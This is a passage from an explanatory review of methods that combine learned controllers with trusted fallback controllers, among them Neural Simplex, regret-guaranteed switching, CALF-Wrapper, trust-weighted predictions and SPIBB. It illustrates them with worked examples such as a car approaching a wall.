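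The training never uses the baseline's own commands as examples, because the network might then copy the baseline's caution. An earlier inverted pendulum experiment by Phan and colleagues supports penalising bad commands. They trained some networks by replacing each dangerous command with a safe one and having the network learn only from the replacement. All of those networks later issued a dangerous command in every one of 1,000 tests, while the networks trained on penalised mistakes never issued one.

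Neural Simplex has two possible conditions for returning control. One simulates the neural controller for T steps and requires that none of them would trigger a fallback. The other requires the plant to be far enough from the states that would. The rover uses the distance condition:

nearest obstacle ≥ m × v_max × Δt + d_safe + d_brake + ε.

With the paper's values, this is 5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.81 metres. At full speed, the rover falls back if its next step would leave less than 0.41 metres. After control returns to the new estimator, the rover therefore has at least four steps, or 0.4 seconds, before another fallback.

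The rover fell back to the baseline in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs. The baseline was in control for 70,974 steps, each of which updated the network once. The researchers then tested several versions of the network without a fallback, using the same 1,000 starting positions for each.

| Retraining updates | Would have triggered a fallback | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
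| 0 | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| About 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than 3 million extra steps of ordinary training, so longer training alone does not explain the improvement. After 20,000 updates, however, the network was safer but ran out of time more often and had a slightly lower average reward. Engineers should therefore test each retrained version before it regains control. The rover also still needs its fallback, because eight failures remained even though the obstacles were in the same places throughout training and testing.

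The other main test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its baseline controller turns the pump off, because nothing can remove insulin already given. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network, which triggered fallbacks in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In separate tests from 1,000 starting states, the original network always reached an unrecoverable state and the retrained one never did.

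Phan and colleagues point out that the return condition does not affect safety, since the decision module still checks every command after the return. Both this argument and the retraining depend on full knowledge of the plant's state. If a camera fault caused the fallback, a simulation that gives the network the true position will not reproduce the fault, so the network may pass the simulation and regain control while the real camera is still wrong.

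Retraining an estimator also requires correct answers. After it stops, a car can work some out by measuring the remaining gap and adding the distance its wheels rolled since each image was taken.

### How much data justifies using a learned controller?

Neural Simplex needs a good model of the plant. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Abbaszadeh Chekan, Etesami and Langbort, 2026) instead lets the system learn the model and use a fallback until it has enough data.

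The plant passes through a series of modes, like a patient who receives one treatment after another. In each mode, the next state is a linear function of the current state and command, with unknown coefficients, plus random noise. The algorithm chooses the commands and how long to stay in each mode. For each mode, it also has a fallback controller that is known to be stable.

When the plant enters a mode at step t, the algorithm uses the learned controller only if

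(n + c)^(1/2 − ζ) ≥ ln(2dt/δ).

Here n is the number of steps the plant has spent in this mode, d is the number of state variables, and δ sets the permitted risk. The constant c depends on the plant, and ζ sets how quickly the algorithm reduces the small random variations it adds to its commands. The system uses these variations to learn how the plant responds, even while the fallback is running.

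When ζ is 1/4, the paper's best choice, n + c must be at least the fourth power of the logarithm. For two state variables and δ = 0.05, this threshold is about 64,000 at step 100,000 and about 110,000 at step 1,000,000. The threshold grows much more slowly than time, so the total number of fallback steps is at most the number of modes times a similar fourth power. A mode that the plant hasn't visited for a long time can lose its approval, because t has grown while n has not.

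The algorithm also calculates a dwell time from its estimates:

(ln ρ + ln χ − ln α) / (−ln(1 − η)) steps.

The product ρχ corresponds to μ, η is the fraction by which the energy-like number falls per step, and α is how far the squared state must shrink before the next switch, apart from noise. If ρχ = 4, η = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the plant must stay in the mode for 20 steps. Uncertain estimates make the wait longer.

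Regret is the extra cost compared with a benchmark that knows the coefficients from the start. Apart from logarithmic factors, the expected regret grows no faster than

M^(1/4) × S^(3/4) + S_m,

where M is the number of modes, S is the number of switches and S_m is the number of "malignant" switches. A switch is benign if the new mode's long-run cost is no higher than the old one's from any state, and malignant otherwise. Without malignant switches, 16 times as many switches would cause only about 8 times as much regret, so the extra cost per switch would halve.

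In practice the second term matters more. If a plant alternates between two modes with different costs, switches in at most one direction can be benign, so at least half of all switches are malignant. With M modes that all have different costs, at least one in every M consecutive switches is malignant. For a fixed set of such modes, the bound therefore grows in proportion to the number of switches, so it doesn't show that the extra cost per switch ever disappears.

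The theory also assumes that the measured state is correct. It can determine when the system has learned enough about the plant, but not when a faulty estimator has recovered.

### Removing the baseline after training

In *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026) use the baseline only as a training aid. At first it chooses most of the actions, and the learned controller then takes over more of them on a schedule. In the main experiments, the baseline was no longer used after 2.7 million of the 3 million training steps.

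The researchers measured performance during the last 300,000 steps, using two learning algorithms, TD3 and SAC. In one task, an underwater vehicle had to reach a goal and avoid a contaminated zone. In the other, a robot had to collect a moving treasure on its way to a goal.

| Controller | Vehicle reached goal | Depth of entry into contaminated zone | Robot reached goal | Robot collected treasure |
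|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 0.54 | 100% | 17.3% |
| Learned, TD3 | 99.15% | 0.010 | 94.11% | 99.78% |
| Learned, SAC | 99.45% | 0.005 | 85.05% | 99.56% |

The learned controllers did the whole task much better, but they sometimes failed to reach a goal that the baseline always reached. Removing the baseline too early made this worse.

A theorem limits how much removing the baseline can reduce the probability of settling near the goal. Suppose the system with its baseline settles in a region near the goal with probability 1 − ε, and the greatest distance between the paths with and without the baseline is at most Δ on average. The learned controller alone then settles within an extra distance r of that region with probability at least 1 − ε − Δ/r. If Δ is 0.02 metres and r is 0.4 metres, this probability is at most five percentage points lower than with the baseline.

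Bolychev and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee any safety limits. That is acceptable when a failed run can be repeated, but a car approaching a wall should keep its baseline controller no matter how well training went.

### What evidence should restore trust?

A period without alarms is strong evidence that the new estimator is fixed only if it includes the conditions that caused the fallback. Suppose the estimator failed in low sun, and engineers think there is an even chance that their repair worked. If it didn't, the estimator will fail in 30% of low-sun approaches and no others.

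| Approaches since the repair, all without a failure | Probability that the fault remains |
|---|---|
| 100, none in low sun | 50% |
| 100, each with a 1% chance of low sun | 43% |
| 10, all in low sun | 3% |

Ten relevant approaches provide much better evidence than a hundred ordinary ones, but they still provide little evidence about rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that the estimator fails in fewer than 1% of approaches in low sun, engineers would need 299 such approaches without a failure.

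The conditions that triggered a fallback may never recur while the baseline is driving, just as they may be missing from the logs from before deployment. Engineers can replay recordings of those conditions, as long as they keep some of the recordings out of the retraining. They can also recreate the conditions on a test track with a soft barrier in place of the wall.

The evidence needed before returning control to the new estimator depends on what else protects the car. If the old estimator's error bound still holds, the switching rule will catch a mistaken return, and the car loses only some comfort and time. If the cause of the disagreement is still unknown, that bound may have failed, and an automatic return would put the car back at speed with no reliable check on its distance to the wall. In that case, the fallback should latch until someone has tested both estimators against an independent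 measurement.

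## What does a fallback guarantee about performance?

A car that latches into its fallback and never moves again stays within its safety limits but never reaches its destination. Designers may also want a guarantee that the machine will eventually reach its goal, or that it will perform nearly as well as the better of its two controllers.

None of these guarantees implies the others. Suppose the car has to park two metres from the wall. It could stop 40 metres away and stay there, which is safe but never reaches the goal. It could also park perfectly after scraping a gatepost, which breaks a safety limit. Even if it parks faster than the baseline on average, it may still hit the wall once in a thousand runs.

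### Reaching the goal eventually

CALF-Wrapper, which Malaniya and colleagues published in November 2026, concerns the second promise. It combines a baseline that reliably reaches the goal, even if slowly, with a learned controller trained to earn a high reward. Such controllers often come with a critic, a network that estimates how much reward the controller will earn from the current state on. The method is called CALF, for "critic as Lyapunov function", because a rising estimate plays much the same role as falling energy.

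The wrapper stores the critic's estimate at the start, then follows these rules at every step:

1. If the plant is in the goal region, the baseline acts.
2. Otherwise, if the critic's estimate beats the stored value by at least a margin ν, the learned controller acts and the new estimate replaces the stored one.
3. If it doesn't, the learned controller still acts with probability pλᵗ, where t is the number of steps so far and λ is less than 1. This chance fades over time.
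4. In all other cases, the baseline acts.

With a margin of 1 and a stored value of −50, an estimate of −49.5 leaves the baseline in control. An estimate of −48.8 gives control to the learned controller, which can then act under the second rule again only if a later estimate is at least −47.8.

The proof that the plant still reaches its goal is a counting argument. The critic's estimate has an upper limit, and every acceptance under the second rule raises the stored value by at least ν, so only finitely many such acceptances can occur. The random acceptances are also finite, with probability 1, because their probabilities add up to at most p/(1 − λ). After the last acceptance, the baseline controls the plant forever. If the baseline reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − ε from any state, so does the combined system.

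This argument holds even if the critic is inaccurate. The critic's values only need an upper limit, which engineers can impose by capping them. But the baseline must be able to reach the goal from every state the learned controller might leave the plant in. This is possible for a pendulum, which can always swing up again, but not for a car that has hit a wall and can't go on to park.

The theorem also doesn't limit how long the system may take to settle near the goal. In the pendulum task, where the margin is about 0.0155, the second rule could accept the learned controller more than 19,000 times if the critic's estimate starts at −300 and cannot exceed 0. Each test run lasted only 200 steps. A second theorem bounds the probability of settling near the goal by a given time, but that time grows with the number of possible acceptances. If the baseline needed 100 uninterrupted steps to settle,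 the bound would apply only after about 1.9 million steps. The evidence for good behaviour within 200 steps therefore comes from the experiments.

Malaniya and colleagues tested four simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a cart, and the underwater-vehicle and treasure-collecting tasks from the previous section. They tried six settings of the random acceptance. The one they recommend, called Guarded, is meant to give the learned controller at least 10% of the steps. For well-trained controllers, the following table gives the average score over 100 runs and the share of runs that ended at the goal. Higher (less negative) scores are better.

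| Task | Baseline alone | Learned controller alone | Guarded wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −373 (100%) | −341 (77%) | −203 (100%) |
| Pole on a cart | −763 (100%) | −625 (92%) | −481 (100%) |
| Underwater vehicle | −660 (100%) | −539 (100%) | −498 (100%) |

The combination can do better than either controller alone because each can act where it is stronger. Across four tasks with six settings each, it scored significantly better than both controllers in 9 of 24 comparisons.

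The treasure-collecting robot can get a misleadingly high score without reaching the goal, because the treasure is worth 50 points. The Guarded setting scored 33.3 and reached the goal in every run. A setting that gave the learned controller at least 70% of the steps scored 34.0 but reached the goal in only 6% of runs.

With a badly trained learned controller, the Guarded underwater vehicle still reached its goal in all 100 runs, but it scored −1,889, far below the baseline's −660 on its own. The guarantee of reaching the goal therefore doesn't limit how much the learned controller can worsen performance along the way.

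The comparison also included networks trained to treat a failure to reach the goal as a cost. Once well trained, these networks reached the goal in 99–100% of runs. Early in training, they reached it in 0%, 97%, 1% and 79% of runs on the four tasks, while the Guarded wrapper reached it in every run at every stage. Even a hundred successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%, at 95% confidence.

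To test a faulty critic, the researchers added random noise to its estimates, with no random acceptance. All runs reached the goal, even when the noise had a standard deviation 200 times the margin. But the underwater vehicle's score fell from −560 to −658, almost exactly what the baseline scored alone, and the robot's fell from 23.4 to −22.3. The scores probably fell because one falsely high estimate raises the stored value, and later estimates then rarely exceed it.

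The noise was independent from step to step, so these tests did not cover a critic whose error drifts. A constant error mostly cancels out, because it also raises the stored value. But if the critic's estimate drifted steadily upwards, the learned controller could keep acting until the estimate reached its limit, even if the plant was getting no closer to its goal.

Malaniya and colleagues emphasise that CALF-Wrapper does not prevent safety violations on the way to the goal. They leave guaranteeing both safety and reaching the goal to future work, but their counting argument suggests a way to do it. Suppose a decision module also applies the Simplex switching rule, with a baseline that reaches the goal from every state in its recoverable set. The switching rule can only replace learned commands with baseline ones, so the learned controller still acts only finitely often. The plant also never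 leaves the recoverable set, so the baseline no longer has to reach the goal from every possible state.

### Doing nearly as well as the better controller

Li, Yang and colleagues (2021) study the third promise in *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions*. Their controller receives predictions of future disturbances, such as gusts of wind, but the predictions may be wrong. The plant is linear, and the cost is a sum of squared deviations and squared commands. They measure performance by the competitive ratio, the controller's cost divided by the lowest cost achievable with perfect knowledge of the future. A ratio of 1.2 means the controller's cost is 20% above that minimum.

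A method is β-consistent if its ratio is at most β when the predictions are exact, and γ-robust if its ratio is at most γ however wrong they are. Trusting the predictions completely gives perfect consistency, but a bad prediction can make the ratio arbitrarily high. A method that ignores them is robust but does no better when they are good.

A controller with a latching fallback uses the predictions until their total error exceeds a tiny threshold, then stops using them permanently. Li and colleagues prove that this method is perfectly consistent and, over a long run, as robust as the best controller without predictions. But they call it unsatisfying because it improves on that controller only if the predictions are perfect. A forecast that is wrong by 1% would help almost as little as a random one.

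Engineers therefore can't judge a fallback only by its consistency, the bound when predictions are perfect, and its robustness, the bound when they are terrible. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, a 2026 survey of the wider field, notes that even the best possible pair of these bounds may not limit how much performance degrades when errors are small but not zero. Engineers also need smoothness, a bound that rises gradually with the error.

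Li and colleagues get such a bound with a trust parameter λ, which is unrelated to the λ in CALF-Wrapper. Their controller applies a fraction λ of the correction computed from the predictions, so it ignores them at λ = 0 and uses them fully at λ = 1.

Suppose a headwind would slow a car by 1 m/s², and the controller cancels λ times the predicted effect. The following table gives the square of the remaining acceleration.

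| Predicted effect of the wind | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² (exact) | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 m/s² (too strong) | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |
| −3 m/s² (wrong direction) | 1 | 6.25 | 16 |

The general bound on the competitive ratio has the same structure:

1 + 2H × min{λ²ε/OPT + (1 − λ)²/C, 1/C + λ²W/OPT}.

OPT is the lowest possible cost, ε measures the total prediction error, W measures the size of the predictions themselves, and H and C are constants that depend on the plant and the cost. The λ² term is the added cost of trusting wrong predictions, and the (1 − λ)² term is the added cost of not trusting right ones. If 2H/C is 1, the controller that ignores predictions (λ = 0) has a cost of at most twice the optimum, and setting λ to 1/2 lowers that bound to 1.25 times the optimum when the predictions are exact.

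The second expression inside the brackets keeps the bound finite when the error is large. But that expression grows with W, so for any λ above 0 it is useful only if the predictions are bounded. A forecast of an impossibly strong wind should therefore be capped at a plausible value before the controller uses it.

The best λ depends on the prediction error, which nobody knows in advance. The researchers' self-tuning method chooses, at each step, the λ that would have worked best so far. In a simplified form that ignores how disturbances carry over to later steps, this is

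λ = (sum of disturbance × prediction) / (sum of prediction²).

If the last three disturbances were 1, 2 and 1 and the predictions were 2, 4 and 2, then λ = 12/24 = 0.5. Halving the predictions would have made them exact.

The self-tuning method's competitive ratio is at most

1 + 2Hε/(OPT + Cε),

plus a term that grows with how much the disturbances and predictions vary over time. The first part never exceeds 1 + 2H/C, however large the error becomes. In simulations of a robot following a path and a charging station for electric cars, the method did nearly as well as the best fixed λ chosen afterwards.

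The variation term matters most when an estimator suddenly fails. If the predictions are exact for 1,000 steps in which every disturbance is 1, and then have the wrong sign for 100 steps, the simplified formula gives λ = (1,000 − 100)/1,100 = 0.82. At ten steps a second, the controller would still trust the predictions at 82% ten seconds after they became wrong. A method that learns how much to trust an estimator from a long history is better suited to lasting differences in prediction quality than to sudden faults.

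*Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) removes the variation term for linear plants and extends the approach to nonlinear plants with limits on their states and commands. The controller updates its trust in the forecasts with an online learning method that allows for delay, because a forecast can't be scored until the period it covers is over. With one-second forecasts, the feedback arrives one second late, and by then a car at 10 m/s has travelled 10 metres.

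The safety limits in this paper rely on the strong assumption that a command that keeps the plant within its limits under one possible value of the uncertain quantities does so under all of them. The car and wall example violates this assumption when the distance is uncertain, because holding speed is safe if the wall is 22 metres away and unsafe if it is 13. The method can therefore set how far to trust a forecast that affects cost, but it can't replace the switching rule where the forecast determines what is safe.

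### When is it safe to blend two controllers?

The trust parameter λ blends two controllers, which is risky in general. It works in the 2021 method because both controllers respond to the plant's state in the same way. They differ only in an added correction for future disturbances, so changing λ cannot make the feedback loop unstable.

Two controllers that respond differently to the state can each be stable and still be unstable when averaged. Suppose a plant has two deviations, x and y, that should both be zero, and that the next deviations depend linearly on the command:

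- The first controller makes the next x equal to 4y and the next y equal to 0.
- The second controller makes the next x equal to 0 and the next y equal to 4x.

If both deviations start at 1, the first controller takes the plant to (4, 0) and then to (0, 0), and the second takes it to (0, 4) and then to (0, 0). Each controller clears one deviation by temporarily enlarging the other. If their commands are averaged, the next x is 2y and the next y is 2x, so the plant goes to (2, 2), (4, 4), (8, 8) and so on.

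Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control*, consider a linear plant with several states and a separate command for each. They prove that for almost any controller and any blending weight strictly between 0 and 1, there is a second controller that is stable alone but makes the blend unstable. Testing two controllers separately therefore cannot show that their blend is safe, though the result doesn't mean that most blends fail.

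They make the blend temporary. The learned controller starts with full weight, which falls by at least a fixed amount α at every step until it reaches zero or the plant reaches its target. If α is 0.05, blending ends after at most 20 steps. A stable linear baseline then has full control, and the learned controller's weight never rises again.

Li and colleagues prove that the plant's deviation eventually shrinks exponentially if the part of the plant missing from the linear model is small enough, but the deviation may grow first. Their bound contains a factor (μ/γ) raised to the number of blending steps, where γ is the rate at which the baseline reduces the deviation and μ depends partly on the learned controller's error. If μ is twice γ and blending lasts 20 steps, this factor is about a million, so the theorem does not guarantee that the plant stays within any practical safety limit.

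The second guarantee, a bounded competitive ratio, holds only if the learned controller is already close to optimal. With a bad learned controller, the method guarantees only eventual stability. The 2021 method had a bound for predictions of any quality, but its proof depended on the plant being linear.

One test of the method used electric-car charging, with a controller trained on data from before the COVID-19 pandemic. On days from that period, the method matched the learned controller. After working from home changed when people charged their cars, the method earned an average reward of 1,951, which was 27% more than the learned controller's 1,540. This is a realistic example of conditions changing after an estimator is trained, although a charging station can recover from a bad decision far more easily than a moving car can.

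Blending avoids abrupt changes. Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, give the example of a heart pacemaker, where a jump from 65 to 120 beats per minute could make the patient dizzy. They built a small car that steers by a weighted average of two controllers' outputs. One controller is a neural network that turns camera images into steering commands. The other uses conventional image processing to find the lane markings, and can only steer straight ahead or 30 degrees to either side.

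A reinforcement-learning program chose the weights and adjusted the speed. Its reward rose with speed and fell when the lane finder detected fewer than two markings. The program gave the network a weight of 0.95 on straight sections and about 0.8 in curves.

The lane finder was an unreliable baseline. In the curves at 0.65 m/s, it left the track 10 times in 10 laps, while the network left it 8 times. With learned weights, the car left the track only 3 times in 10 laps at that speed. Ramakrishna and colleagues report 60% fewer departures overall than with the network alone. However, they ran these tests on the same track where the program had learned the weights. The lane finder also supplied the baseline's steering and the reward, so an error in finding the markings could affect both.

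The researchers give no proof of stability and restrict the method to soft constraints, which are rules that a system may occasionally break for a penalty. Staying on a track marked on a laboratory floor is a soft constraint, but not hitting a wall is a hard one.

Another, simpler rule used the disagreement between the two steering commands. If they differed by more than a threshold, the car slowed down and used a fixed blend of 80% network and 20% lane finder. Otherwise it followed the network and sped up. The car left the track more often under this rule than with the learned weights at 0.65 m/s, but slowing down gives any controller more time to correct a mistake.

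### Departing from the baseline only where there is enough data

The methods so far decide during operation how far to trust the new controller. Engineers can also decide beforehand, using logs of the baseline's past behaviour. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, train a new controller from such logs without letting it experiment on the plant. The new controller may depart from the baseline's behaviour only for actions that appear often enough in the logs. In their paper, "safe" means that the new controller earns at least nearly as much reward as the baseline, not that it is physically safe.

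SPIBB counts how often each action occurs in each state. If the count is below a threshold N, the new controller keeps the baseline's probability of taking that action. It gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated reward among those that meet the threshold.

Suppose a car is about 25 metres from the wall, the threshold is 20, and the logs contain 200 decisions in this state.

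| Action | Times in the logs | Baseline's probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake lightly | 140 | 70% | 0% |
| Hold speed | 50 | 25% | 95% |
| Brake fully | 10 | 5% | 5% |

Here, holding speed has the higher estimated reward of the two common actions. Full braking is too rare to judge, so it keeps its 5% probability, even if the ten examples look bad. A variant of the method may reduce the probability of a rare action but never increase it. This variant has no guarantee, but it did better than the original in most of the experiments.

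With probability at least 1 − δ, the original method's new controller earns at most ζ less than the baseline, where

ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) × √((2/N) × ln(2SA × 2^S/δ)) − predicted improvement.

V is the largest possible total reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count.

The bound is very loose. One experiment used a grid of 25 squares with four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a largest reward of 1. With δ = 0.05 and N = 20, the bound's first term is about 128, while the baseline earned 0.4 and the best possible controller 0.6. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 33 million examples of each action in each state. The theorem therefore explains the design but gives no practical protection at the thresholds Laroche and colleagues used.

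The experiments are more persuasive. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of logs and trained a controller on each. Ordinary learning beat the baseline on average, but the worst 1% of its controllers performed far worse than the baseline. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that even large logs contain only one or two examples of them, so a lucky result can make a bad action look excellent. The variant stayed above the baseline even in its worst 1%. Raising the threshold made both versions more cautious.

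In a simulated helicopter task, ordinary learning with a neural network did worse than the baseline on average. The network version of SPIBB did better than the baseline on average with a threshold of 1 or more, and in its worst 10% of runs with a threshold of 8 or more. The theorem does not cover this version because the counts had to be estimated from how similar the states were.

Later work relaxes two of the method's restrictions. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual limit, and reports better average and worst-case results at a threshold of 10. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves bounds for cases where engineers have the logs but not the baseline's program, and must estimate its behaviour. This could help a factory whose control code nobody understands any more. The factory would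 still need the old code as its fallback, because an estimated copy hasn't been tested by years of operation.

SPIBB also assumes that the car knows which state it is in. If the wall is 13 metres away and a faulty estimator gives 22, the controller looks up the wrong state. That state may have plenty of data in favour of holding speed, so a high count doesn't protect against a wrong estimate.

### Comparing the promises

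In the following table, a false alarm is any decision to distrust a good controller or a good prediction. The table leaves out the safety theorems and the regret bound from earlier sections.

| Method | Promise | Main assumptions | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALF-Wrapper | The plant eventually reaches its goal as reliably as under the baseline | Baseline reaches the goal from every state; critic has an upper limit | One baseline step, or many if a false estimate has raised the stored value |
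| Latching on prediction error | Best possible cost with perfect predictions; nearly the best prediction-free cost otherwise | Linear plant, disturbances measured afterwards | No benefit from predictions for the rest of the run |
| Self-tuning trust (2021) | Cost rises gradually with prediction error, up to a limit | Linear plant, bounded predictions, slowly varying conditions | Less benefit from predictions until trust recovers |
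| *Learning-Augmented Control* (2025) | The same for linear plants without the variation term, and a related bound for nonlinear ones | Smooth costs; uncertainty does not change which commands are safe | The same, with delayed feedback |
| Decreasing blend (2022) | Eventual stability; near-optimal cost only if the learned controller is good | Nearly linear plant, stable baseline | Permanent loss of trust for the rest of the run |
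| Dynamic-weighted Simplex | None proved; fewer departures from the track in tests | Occasional violations are acceptable | Some speed and smoothness |
| SPIBB | Average reward not much below the baseline's | Correctly identified states, unchanged conditions, very large logs | Baseline behaviour in that state until engineers collect more data and retrain |
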